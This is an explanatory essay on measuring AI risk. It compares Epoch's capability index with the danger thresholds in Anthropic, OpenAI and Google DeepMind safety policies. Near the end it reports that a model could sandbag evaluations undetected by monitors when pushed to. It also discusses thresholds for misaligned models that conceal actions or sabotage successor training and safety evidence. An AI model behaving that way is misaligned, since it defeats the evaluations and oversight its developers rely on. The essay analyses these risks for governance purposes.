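# Continuous capability scales and discrete danger thresholds in tracking AI risk

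## Two ways of tracking AI risk

Tracking AI risk means measuring AI systems over time to judge how much harm they could do. There are two common approaches. One is to give each AI model a single score for overall ability and follow how the scores change as new models come out. The other is to pick out particular abilities that could lead to catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or automating AI research, and check when a model first has one of them.

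The two approaches can give quite different impressions of the same period. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score from the research group Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, almost linearly. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model of that name meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety policy, because it can find flaws unknown to a program's makers and turn them into working attacks. The steady rise in ECI scores does not show when such an ability appears. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, argues for asking "can it outwit us?" rather than "how smart is it?". Whether an AI can outwit us is closer to what people worry about, but it is much harder to quantify.

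### Basic terms

A *capability* is something a system can do, together with how well it does it and under what conditions, a definition close to the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Repairing a bug in an unfamiliar program is an example. The conditions matter because a model that fails with an hour of computing may succeed with a day of it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence, having an ability, from performance, showing it on some occasion. Tests record performance, so a failed test is weaker evidence about ability than a passed one.

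A *benchmark* is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks. Cybench, for instance, consists of hacking puzzles like those in security competitions. The best models now solve about 93% of it, so it is nearly useless for telling them apart. A *general capability index*, such as the ECI, combines many benchmarks into one number per model, so models can still be compared after any one benchmark becomes too easy.

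A *dangerous capability* is an ability that could enable catastrophic harm, either through misuse or through the system acting on its own. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno counts a skill as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". A good explanation of uranium enrichment doesn't do this for most people, because their constraint is getting centrifuges. But working attack code may be the only thing a criminal gang lacks, so a model's ability to write it may be dangerous.

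*Uplift* is how much more a person or group achieves with an AI system than without it. If 20 out of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 30 out of 100 complete it when they also have a chatbot, the uplift is ten percentage points. Uplift can also be zero or negative. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word suggests an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

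*Propensity* is how readily a system does a harmful thing it is able to do. Two models may both be able to delete the logs that record their actions, while only one tends to. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) places 28 propensities on a scale from −3 to +3 and marks, for each test item, the range within which a system behaves as it should. A system can fail by being too averse to risk or by not being averse enough, so propensities, unlike capabilities, are hard to include in an index on which a higher number always means a better model. A low propensity for harm also does not make a capable model safe, since a perfectly obedient model will obey a malicious user.

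*Risk* combines the probability of a harm with its severity. For misuse, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected harm from one kind of attack as a product:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the harm from each success. A thousand attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $500,000 of harm per success, cause $10 million of harm a year. An AI tool that doubles the success rate doubles the total, and so does one that doubles the number of attempts without making anyone more skilled.

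*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI moves from roughly human-level ability to ability far beyond it. Forecasters usually express it as the time between two milestones. The blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes an older forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within another year.

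### Three things called a threshold

Writers on AI safety use "threshold" to mean a fact about the world, a cutoff on a test, or a clause in a policy.

The *danger threshold* is a fact about the world. It is the level of a dangerous capability above which risk is much higher. Musheno describes it as a gate, the point beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Reaching that point takes money, skill, equipment and access, and AI may supply some of what an actor lacks. A state with its own laboratories already has most of these resources while a lone novice has few, so they need different levels of AI ability to reach it. It therefore makes little sense to speak of the danger threshold for biology or hacking without specifying the actor.

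A *test cutoff* is the score at which evaluators treat a model as having the capability. A *trigger* is the level written into a policy or law at which a developer must act, for instance by adding safeguards before release. Most triggers at AI companies refer to capabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that these triggers therefore use capability as a stand-in for risk, without specifying how likely or severe a harm would have to be to require action.

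For attacks on company networks, a test's cutoff, the point where real danger begins and the trigger in a developer's policy can be far apart. Anterola and colleagues propose a cutoff based on a simulated attack with 32 steps. A model reaches it by completing all the steps at a rate distinguishable from zero, on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Real danger could begin below that cutoff, because a criminal could help the model past the steps where it gets stuck. Success rates also keep rising with the budget, so an attacker who used more tokens could achieve what the model failed to do in the test. Danger could also begin above the cutoff, because a real company may have staff who notice the intruder. Policy triggers differ too. OpenAI's policy refers to what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm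 at severe scale, and Anterola and colleagues note that the same ability can meet OpenAI's trigger without meeting Google DeepMind's. A developer may also deliberately set a trigger low to leave a margin for error. A model that has crossed a trigger therefore may or may not have crossed a danger threshold.

### Jumps, changes of slope and steep climbs

The word "sudden" is nearly as ambiguous as "threshold". Strictly, a sudden change is a jump, in which a quantity goes from one value to another without taking the values in between. Risk can jump even when a model's ability has not changed. For example, once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can copy the model.

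When the slope changes, the quantity keeps rising without a gap, but faster than before. Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year applies to the period after the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. For models without that feature, the figure is 6. A year after a change from 6 to 14, the best model scores 8 points higher than it would have on the old slope, even if there was no sudden jump when the slope changed.

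The remaining pattern is a steep but continuous rise. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height but the slope is still dangerous to ski down.

People arguing about AI often mistake fast progress for discontinuous progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, another LessWrong post, tried to separate the claim that progress will be discontinuous from the claim that it will be fast. Showing that AI has improved without jumps answers only the first claim. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that an AI system or a small group could take over the world without a jump in anything, though she judged this less likely.

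In practice, observers may be unable to tell a jump from a steep climb. The record-setting models of early 2026 were mostly one to three ECI points apart, and the uncertainty range around each score was about six points wide. If an ability goes from absent to reliable within two points, observers see only one model without it and a later model with it. For most purposes, the term *step-like change* is enough. It means a large rise in risk over a small interval of capability or time, whether or not the rise is a strict mathematical jump.

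The choice of scale also affects the shape of the trend. The evaluation group METR measures models by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Time horizons have risen exponentially while the ECI has risen linearly, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the two graphs are essentially the same picture on different axes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes logarithms of the time horizons to make them roughly linear. Rescaling an axis can straighten a curve or make a steep rise look gradual, but it cannot remove a real gap. So when someone reports that AI ability is rising smoothly, the absence of gaps depends less on the choice of scale than the steadiness of the slope does.

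### The risk curve

What connects a smooth score to a step in danger is the *risk curve*. It is the function that gives the probability or expected size of a harm at each level of capability, with safeguards and defences held fixed. On a graph, capability runs along the bottom and risk up the side. Progress in AI is movement along the bottom, and how fast the danger grows depends on the steepness of the curve at that point:

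d*R*/d*t* = *R*′(*c*) × d*c*/d*t*

The rate at which risk *R* rises is the slope of the curve at capability *c* multiplied by the rate at which capability rises. Capability can rise at a constant rate for years while the slope goes from almost zero to very large.

An invented case gives a sense of the sizes involved. Let the probability that a certain attack succeeds be

*R*(*c*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*c* − 160)</sup>)

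where *c* is a score on an index that rises by 14 points a year. At a score of 157 the probability is about 5%, and at 163 it is about 95%. The index covers those six points in roughly five months. A year before it reached 157, the probability was far below one in a million. There is no jump anywhere in this example, and no acceleration in the score.

We don't know whether real risk curves look like that, and a gentle slope is just as easy to write down. The closest thing to a method for drawing a risk curve is in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025). It divides a harmful scenario into steps, ranks the tasks of a relevant benchmark by difficulty, and asks experts how likely each step would be to succeed if a model could do every task up to a given one. The experts answer for about five levels of ability, and the researchers fill in the values between.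 A pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos et al., 2025), gives the example of an expert who raises the estimated chance of creating working malware by 5% after learning that a model can solve a particular Cybench task. Curves of this kind rest on judgement, and with only about five points, a cliff between two of them would look like an ordinary slope.

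The curve also differs for each actor, for the reason Musheno gives, and for each way of releasing a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model the public can reach through an online service. The factor is lower when the developer restricts access and can be higher when the weights are public. Holding safeguards fixed along any one curve separates their effect from that of greater capability.

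A curve showing how risk rises with capability offers a principled way to set a trigger. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using models of how harm comes about to find the level of capability at which risk would exceed that limit. Other industries already have such limits. The UK's nuclear regulator, for example, considers it unacceptable for a plant to expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000. Because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would use the limit to inform the trigger but not to determine it. Their procedure yields a definite trigger even where risk rises gradually, so a trigger is not evidence that risk rises sharply at that point.

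### Takeoff speed and the timing of safeguards

An estimate of takeoff speed depends on whether progress is measured on a continuous index or by milestones. A faster takeoff would appear as a steeper line on the index, or as a shorter wait between one important ability and the next. These measures can disagree. If several danger thresholds lie close together on the index, models improving at their usual rate will cross them in quick succession, and people will experience a fast takeoff even though the index shows no acceleration. Progress on the index can also accelerate across a range that contains no important milestones.

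Safeguards take time to build, so work on them has to start before AI reaches the danger threshold. If a safeguard takes six months to build and the capability index rises by 14 points a year, work has to start about seven points below the threshold. An index is useful for this calculation if someone knows where on it the threshold lies. A test for the dangerous capability itself is better evidence that the threshold is near, but a positive result may come less than six months before the threshold is reached. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may impose useless rules, while those who wait for strong evidence may let serious harm occur first.

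Many developers assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline keeps moving. If each model adds only a little risk compared with the one before, every release can pass its assessment while the total risk rises substantially.

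## What a general capability index measures

A single test can't separate two models if it is far too easy or far too hard for both. The early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives this example and proposes estimating the difficulty of many tests and the ability of many models together. This method became the ECI, which combines 41 tests. Google DeepMind funded the paper and two of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI's *Overview* describes the index as Epoch's independent product.

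### The formula

The ECI borrows its formula from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology* it has this form:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

*C* is the model's ability, which Epoch publishes as the model's ECI. *D* is the test's difficulty, on the same scale as ability. *α* is the test's slope, or how quickly scores improve as ability rises past the difficulty. A model has the same *C* on every test, and a test has the same *D* and *α* for every model. If a model's ability equals the test's difficulty, its expected score is 50%.

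Two of the tests in the index have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. Getting from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep test is therefore good at separating models near its difficulty but nearly useless elsewhere, while a shallow test gives a little information about a wide range of models.

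The fit uses only test scores, not release dates or the amount of computing power that went into each model, so the method doesn't force the best models to fall on a straight line over time.

### Stitching tests together

An invented example with three models and two tests is enough to show how the index compares models that never took the same test.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
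| X | 50% | not taken |
| Y | 88% | 27% |
| Z | not taken | 73% |

Suppose for now that both tests have a slope of 1. Inverting the formula turns each score into a distance between a model and a test. X is level with the easy test, and Y is two units above it. Y is also one unit below the hard test, and Z is one unit above the hard test, so Z is four units above X. We can connect the two tests only because Y took both.

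These distances don't fix a zero point or a unit. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty, or doubling them all while halving the slopes, would leave every expected score unchanged. Epoch sets the zero point and unit by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. If X and Y were those two models, each unit in the example would become ten points. The hard test would then have a difficulty of 160, Z would have an ECI of 170, and both slopes would be 0.1.

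Ho and colleagues had used a different scale, with zero set at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense test. On it, GPT-5 scored about 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, or roughly 13 ECI points.

Z's position depends heavily on the assumption that both tests are equally steep. If the hard test were twice as steep as the easy one, the same four scores would put Z at 160 instead of 170. Another model that took both tests could show whether the slopes are equal. If they are, a model that scores 73% on the easy test should score about 12% on the hard one. If the hard test is twice as steep, it should score about 5%. The index therefore needs many models that have taken the same tests, with scores in the range where they are informative. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

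With real data, no set of abilities, difficulties and slopes reproduces every score. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and looked for the values that made the squared errors small. Epoch has since switched to a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) says one reason for the change is that it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates.

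### Current values, and what they mean in test scores

*The Epoch Brief* of November 11 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 holds the record, with an ECI of 174. GPT-6 Astra held the previous record, with 166. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 two points behind Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol four points behind. The gap between 174 and 166 is approximate because Epoch AI refits the whole index when it adds models or scores. It warns that refitting can slightly change a model's ECI even when the model's own scores haven't changed.

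Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 is above the trend that reasoning models had followed before Astra. As a rough estimate of that trend, growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have reached about 168 by early November 2026.

An ECI value means nothing by itself, but the formula converts it into an expected score on any test in the index. Actual scores that Epoch AI published with the original version of the ECI illustrate the scale. GSM8K consists of school-level word problems, and OTIS Mock AIME consists of practice questions for an American mathematics competition.

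| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | not listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | not listed | 7% | 1% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (January 2025) | 138.6 | not listed | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5, medium effort (August 2025) | 150.0 | not listed | 87% | 25% |

For a model at 174, the current formula predicts scores of about 91% on WeirdML and more than 99% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI scores therefore provide almost no evidence about whether such a model belongs at 174 or 180. The model's position depends on harder tests, whose difficulty is the least certain. Ho and colleagues thought their difficulty estimates for the newest tests were probably somewhat too high, because most models had scored close to zero on them.

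The conversion is also less accurate for individual models than on average. In the same data, Claude Opus 4.1 (without extended thinking), o3-mini and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash are within 0.02 points of each other on the index, at about 138.6, but they scored 40%, 64% and 73% on OTIS Mock AIME. Ho and colleagues also found differences between companies. Several Claude models did better than expected from their general ability on SWE-Bench Verified, which involves repairing real software, and worse than expected on GeoBench, which involves working out where a photograph was taken. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench.

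Epoch publishes separate indices for some fields, and these can reverse the general ranking. Lee reports that Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering against Fable 5.1's 167. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected for a general ECI of 170.

### Whether equal steps are really equal

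Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, and says that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The formula guarantees only that, on any given test, ten more points multiply the odds of success (the expected score divided by the expected shortfall from 100%) by the same factor, whatever the model's starting ECI. The factor is about 8 on ARC-AGI and 2.2 on WeirdML. Test scores alone can't show whether two ten-point rises are equal gains in ability.

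Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the intervals between models come from the choice of a logistic curve. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture, and worries more about the assumption that every test's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models. The index might then rise in a straight line even while progress slowed, if newer tests happened to cover narrower ranges of ability.

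When Epoch AI launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, so a steady gain of 14 points a year means a roughly sevenfold increase in the time horizon every year. Whether progress looks steady therefore depends on the unit. A change of pace can still be measured in ECI points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has grown nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

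### The mix of tests

The 38 tests in the original paper lean towards mathematics and reasoning, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge. They range from old tests of common sense, which are trivial for recent models, to FrontierMath. Several cover agentic work, in which a model takes a series of actions. In OSWorld models operate a computer, in Terminal Bench they use a command line, and in The Agent Company they carry out tasks in a simulated business. These tasks are closer to real jobs than exam questions are, but Ho and colleagues still consider benchmarks in general unrealistic and far from covering all economically useful work.

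Cybench is the only cybersecurity test on that list. Epoch's separate Cyber ECI uses many more, most of which don't count toward the general score. A model could therefore become much better at hacking with only a small direct effect on its general ECI. It would presumably have improved at other things too, since scores on different tests have tended to rise together so far, but that pattern might not continue.

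The ECI includes no test of wet-lab skill, meaning the ability to carry out biological or chemical experiments by hand or to guide someone else through them. Its closest tests are written science questions, such as those in GPQA Diamond. A model can answer these well without being able to tell a novice why a cell culture keeps dying, and the ECI contains no direct evidence of whether a given model can do so.

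How much each test counts depends partly on how its makers happened to group the questions, because the fit uses one average score per test rather than the answers to individual questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a test into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

The original data also left out systems that wrap a model in software built for one particular test, because such systems rarely have scores on anything else. This makes sense for comparing models, but a determined user can build such software for a harmful task, so a model's general score may understate what that user can do with it. Scores can also be too high, because developers can train for well-known tests and may report only their flattering results. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running some tests itself and by using independent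 leaderboards, which publish results whether or not they are good.

The index also has no point marked "human level". *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a LessWrong post that adds human results to the data, explains why it would be hard to add one. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, so a single order of difficulty doesn't suit both. The post tries giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The lack of an agreed human-level value is an obstacle to measuring takeoff speed with the ECI, because takeoff starts at roughly that level.

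### Reported uncertainty

Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval with each score, except for the two anchor models, whose values it fixes by definition. If the assumptions of the fit are right, there is a 90% chance that a model's ability, measured relative to the two anchors, lies inside its interval. Epoch gives Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 14 points a year, that interval covers about six months of progress.

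The interval doesn't cover the possibility that the logistic curve is wrong or that the tests are a poor sample of what matters. Smaller technical choices can also affect the results. The Bayesian fit can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%, a choice Tim H (2026) examines in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Taken at face value, a score of 99.9% on a test as steep as ARC-AGI places a model 33 points above the test's difficulty, while a score of 99% places it 22 points above. The full fit weighs such a score against all the others, so the effect on a model's ECI should be much smaller than this 11-point difference.

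Changes in the pace of progress are harder to establish than the ranking of two models that are far apart on the index. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress, and under realistic conditions their method detected it within two or three months. The method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulations where the speed had not changed. The researchers recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate further, alongside other evidence. The false alarms seriously limit the index's use as an early warning of a fast takeoff, though better statistical methods might reduce them.

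### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic maintains its own version of the index, here called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an entry in a set of online notes, Anthropic introduced it in the safety evaluations for Claude Mythos Preview to track how capabilities progress over time. AECI uses the same mathematics as Epoch's index, since Anthropic started from Epoch's code, but mostly different data. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic, according to *Epoch AI*, another entry in the notes.

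AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values because the link between the internal and public data is sparse. In the invented example, only Y connected X and Z, and a different assumption about one slope moved Z by ten points. A sparse link between two large groups of tests leaves the same kind of doubt about how they line up. A model with an AECI of 160 may therefore be better or worse than one with an ECI of 160.

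One can still compare AECI values with each other, and their growth since October 2025 matters for Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Hundreds of tests should also let Anthropic place a new model more precisely than 41 would, if enough of them are neither too easy nor too hard for it. But because most of the tests are internal, people outside the company can't recompute the index or see how much a rise in it depends on the choice of tests.

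## How danger thresholds are written, and why crossings are disputed

AI developers write danger thresholds as descriptions of what a system could do, or could help someone do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with policies of this kind and defines capability thresholds as the points where particular abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". That definition combines a danger threshold with a trigger for new mitigations. People can therefore disagree about whether danger begins at the level described and about whether a given model fits the description.

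### The parts of a threshold

A threshold for misuse must specify an actor, a task, a baseline and a level of harm. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

For known weapons, a system reaches Anthropic's threshold if it can "significantly help" someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage and use it. Anthropic doesn't specify what the help should be compared with, so people can disagree about whether a system has reached the threshold. For example, a chatbot that explains laboratory methods clearly may help much more than a textbook but hardly more than last year's chatbot.

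For novel weapons, the actor is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The task runs from designing a new agent to dispersing it. A system reaches the threshold if the team could do all this with its help, but with only the best AI models of 2023 would have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is therefore fixed. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

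A fixed baseline prevents gradual increases in capability from going unnoticed, but it becomes harder to apply over time because researchers have to estimate what a team would achieve without tools that everyone in the field now uses.

These thresholds describe different abilities, not lower and higher levels of the same one. A model could supply the rare expertise that a team of PhDs lacks and still be unable to teach a novice to keep a cell culture alive. The thresholds themselves can also change. Anthropic revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026 to match the threat it had in mind more closely, and a revision like that can change whether a model crosses the threshold even if its abilities stay the same.

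The policy's threshold for misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend, can be met without a malicious user. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately able to pursue goals autonomously and conceal what they are doing. It must also be plausible that such a system could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

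Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so a company could cross this threshold by giving an existing model control of its training systems, even though the model's score on a general index would stay the same. The threshold doesn't depend on the model's propensity for sabotage either, because it concerns what the system could do if someone had directed it towards sabotage, deliberately or by accident. Evidence that the model has no tendency towards sabotage is used later, as part of the argument that using the model is safe.

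### Company thresholds compared

OpenAI uses two capability levels. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could open unprecedented new routes. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, which is far less than the harm from a pandemic like COVID-19.

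Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also covers Google DeepMind's models, sets "critical capability levels" for severe harm. Version 3.1 added "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, an even earlier baseline than the 2023 one Anthropic uses.

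| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Critical level: gives uplift in high-impact attacks at severe scale |
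| Autonomy | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No threshold, only research into possible ones | Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
| AI research | Could replace the whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Critical levels: use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, or the model can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |

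Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra would not cross one there. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, note that earlier versions of the policy listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment, and that version 3.0 dropped the reference. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may have come to think cyberattacks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI evidently either disagrees or has a lower standard for what counts as a catastrophe.

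The autonomy row has surprisingly little in it, given how often people name "operating on its own" as the moment to watch for. Anthropic once had a threshold for autonomous replication, the ability of a system to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that called for further evaluation but did not automatically require stricter safeguards. It explained that it had chosen the original level to have some threshold while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer thought abilities at that level justified stricter safeguards. OpenAI likewise lists long-range autonomy and autonomous replication as subjects for research. Autonomy makes many kinds of harm easier, but it is hard to say how much autonomy is dangerous without specifying what the system can access and what it would do with that access.

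The thresholds for AI research differ in how early a developer could detect a crossing. Google's automation level concerns what a model can do, so evaluators could in principle test for it before anyone uses the model. The acceleration level is reached only once researchers have used the model and progress has sped up as a result. That evidence is more convincing, but it becomes available only after the acceleration has begun.

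Companies have also written thresholds before deciding what to do when a model crosses them. When version 2 of OpenAI's framework came out, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, with Astra already in development, OpenAI introduced isolated test environments and universal monitoring, and paused any work on the model that did not meet the new requirements. The company has since announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it will revise the framework.

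### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Most thresholds in the table are *capability thresholds*. Their main advantage is that evaluators can test a model for an ability before release. Their disadvantage is that the same ability can carry very different risks. An attack tool with the same capability is less dangerous when only vetted security staff can use it, and less dangerous still once its targets have fixed their software.

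A *risk threshold* states directly how much risk is too much. In an example from Koessler and colleagues, an AI system must not increase, by more than a given number of percentage points, the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Such a limit takes safeguards and defences into account, and regulators could compare it with limits in other industries. But someone has to estimate the chance of events that have never happened. Anterola and colleagues' formula for expected harm multiplies three factors. If each could be three times too high or too low, the result could be 27 times too high or too low.

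A threshold can depend on both a model's capabilities and the harm expected from them. Google's critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to expected harm, so an evaluator applying it has to judge the attackers, their targets and their chances of success, as well as the model.

A *training-compute threshold* is set on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10<sup>26</sup>. Developers can calculate the figure before training starts, and a regulator can roughly check it from the number of chips and how long they ran. Nobody has to find out what the model can do, and the model can't influence the result.

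The count of training operations is a weak measure of danger, however. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. A model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, so a developer could build an equally capable model while staying far below California's threshold. The count also excludes the computing power used to run the model, even though models succeed more often in simulated network attacks when users give them more of it. Compute thresholds are still an easy way to decide which developers must test their models, but they are a poor substitute for those tests in decisions about safeguards. OpenAI relies on compute thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, but not in its Preparedness Framework.

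### Why crossings are hard to establish

Crossings are disputed partly because the thresholds are worded imprecisely. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack requires working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", but gives no number for "many". The evidence in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) includes complete attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, along with two unknown flaws that the model discovered during another test. This is strong evidence of an alarming ability, but whether it amounts to "many" systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI judged that the results, taken together, were enough.

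More exact wording would have its own drawback, because a precise test can easily measure the wrong thing. In 2024 Anthropic stopped tying its thresholds to tests chosen in advance, on the grounds that such tests could miss new risks or trigger safeguards well before a model reached the level of capability that worried it.

Tests also become too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A test can stop being useful very quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking puzzles in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

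Easy tests are also much better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide someone through making one, but answering them all doesn't show that a model has the practical skill to do so.

Studies with human participants come closer to the real question, but they are slow and often inconclusive. If a chatbot raises novices' success rate from 20% to 30% in a trial with 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points, so the chatbot may not have helped at all or may have more than doubled the success rate. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants. If the study takes nine months and the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, then by the time the results come out, the newest model will be about ten points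 ahead of the one studied.

*Elicitation* means getting a model to show the most it can do, for example by giving it better tools, more attempts or more computing time. If evaluators put in less effort than an attacker would, they underestimate the danger. Anthropic's 2024 policy therefore required evaluators to match the effort they would expect from attackers. That is hard to guarantee for a model that will be in use for months, because users may invent tools and techniques that no evaluator had thought of.

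A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This makes a low score weaker evidence of safety, because monitoring a model's reasoning can't be relied on to reveal sandbagging. It doesn't show that Astra sandbags when nobody has asked it to.

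### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic faced most of these problems with biological weapons. Its 2023 policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models up to a certain level of ability. ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft. If a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have the next set in place or pause. In May 2025, according to Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the kind of uplift that required ASL-3. It released the model with ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that they were required.

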